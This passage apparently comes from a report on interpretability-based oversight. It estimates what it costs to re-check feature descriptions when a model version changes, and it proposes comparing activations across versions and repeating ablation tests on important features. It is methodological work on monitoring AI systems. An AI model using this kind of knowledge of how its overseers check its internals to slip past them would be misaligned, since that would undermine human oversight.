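Even judging all 67 again takes only 134 minutes, so starting over is practical for a single task. But if only 30% of a full catalog of half a million descriptions carried over, automated testing of the rest would cost about $110,000 at the rate assumed earlier, and each new version could cost that much again.

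A computer can do most of the work of checking which descriptions still hold by running the same text through both versions of the model and comparing each feature's activations. People would then need to judge again only the features whose activations had changed. Doing the whole check by hand would save little, because reading 20 passages for a feature takes as long as judging it again. A feature can be active on the same text but affect the output differently, so the overseer should also repeat the ablation test on the most important features.
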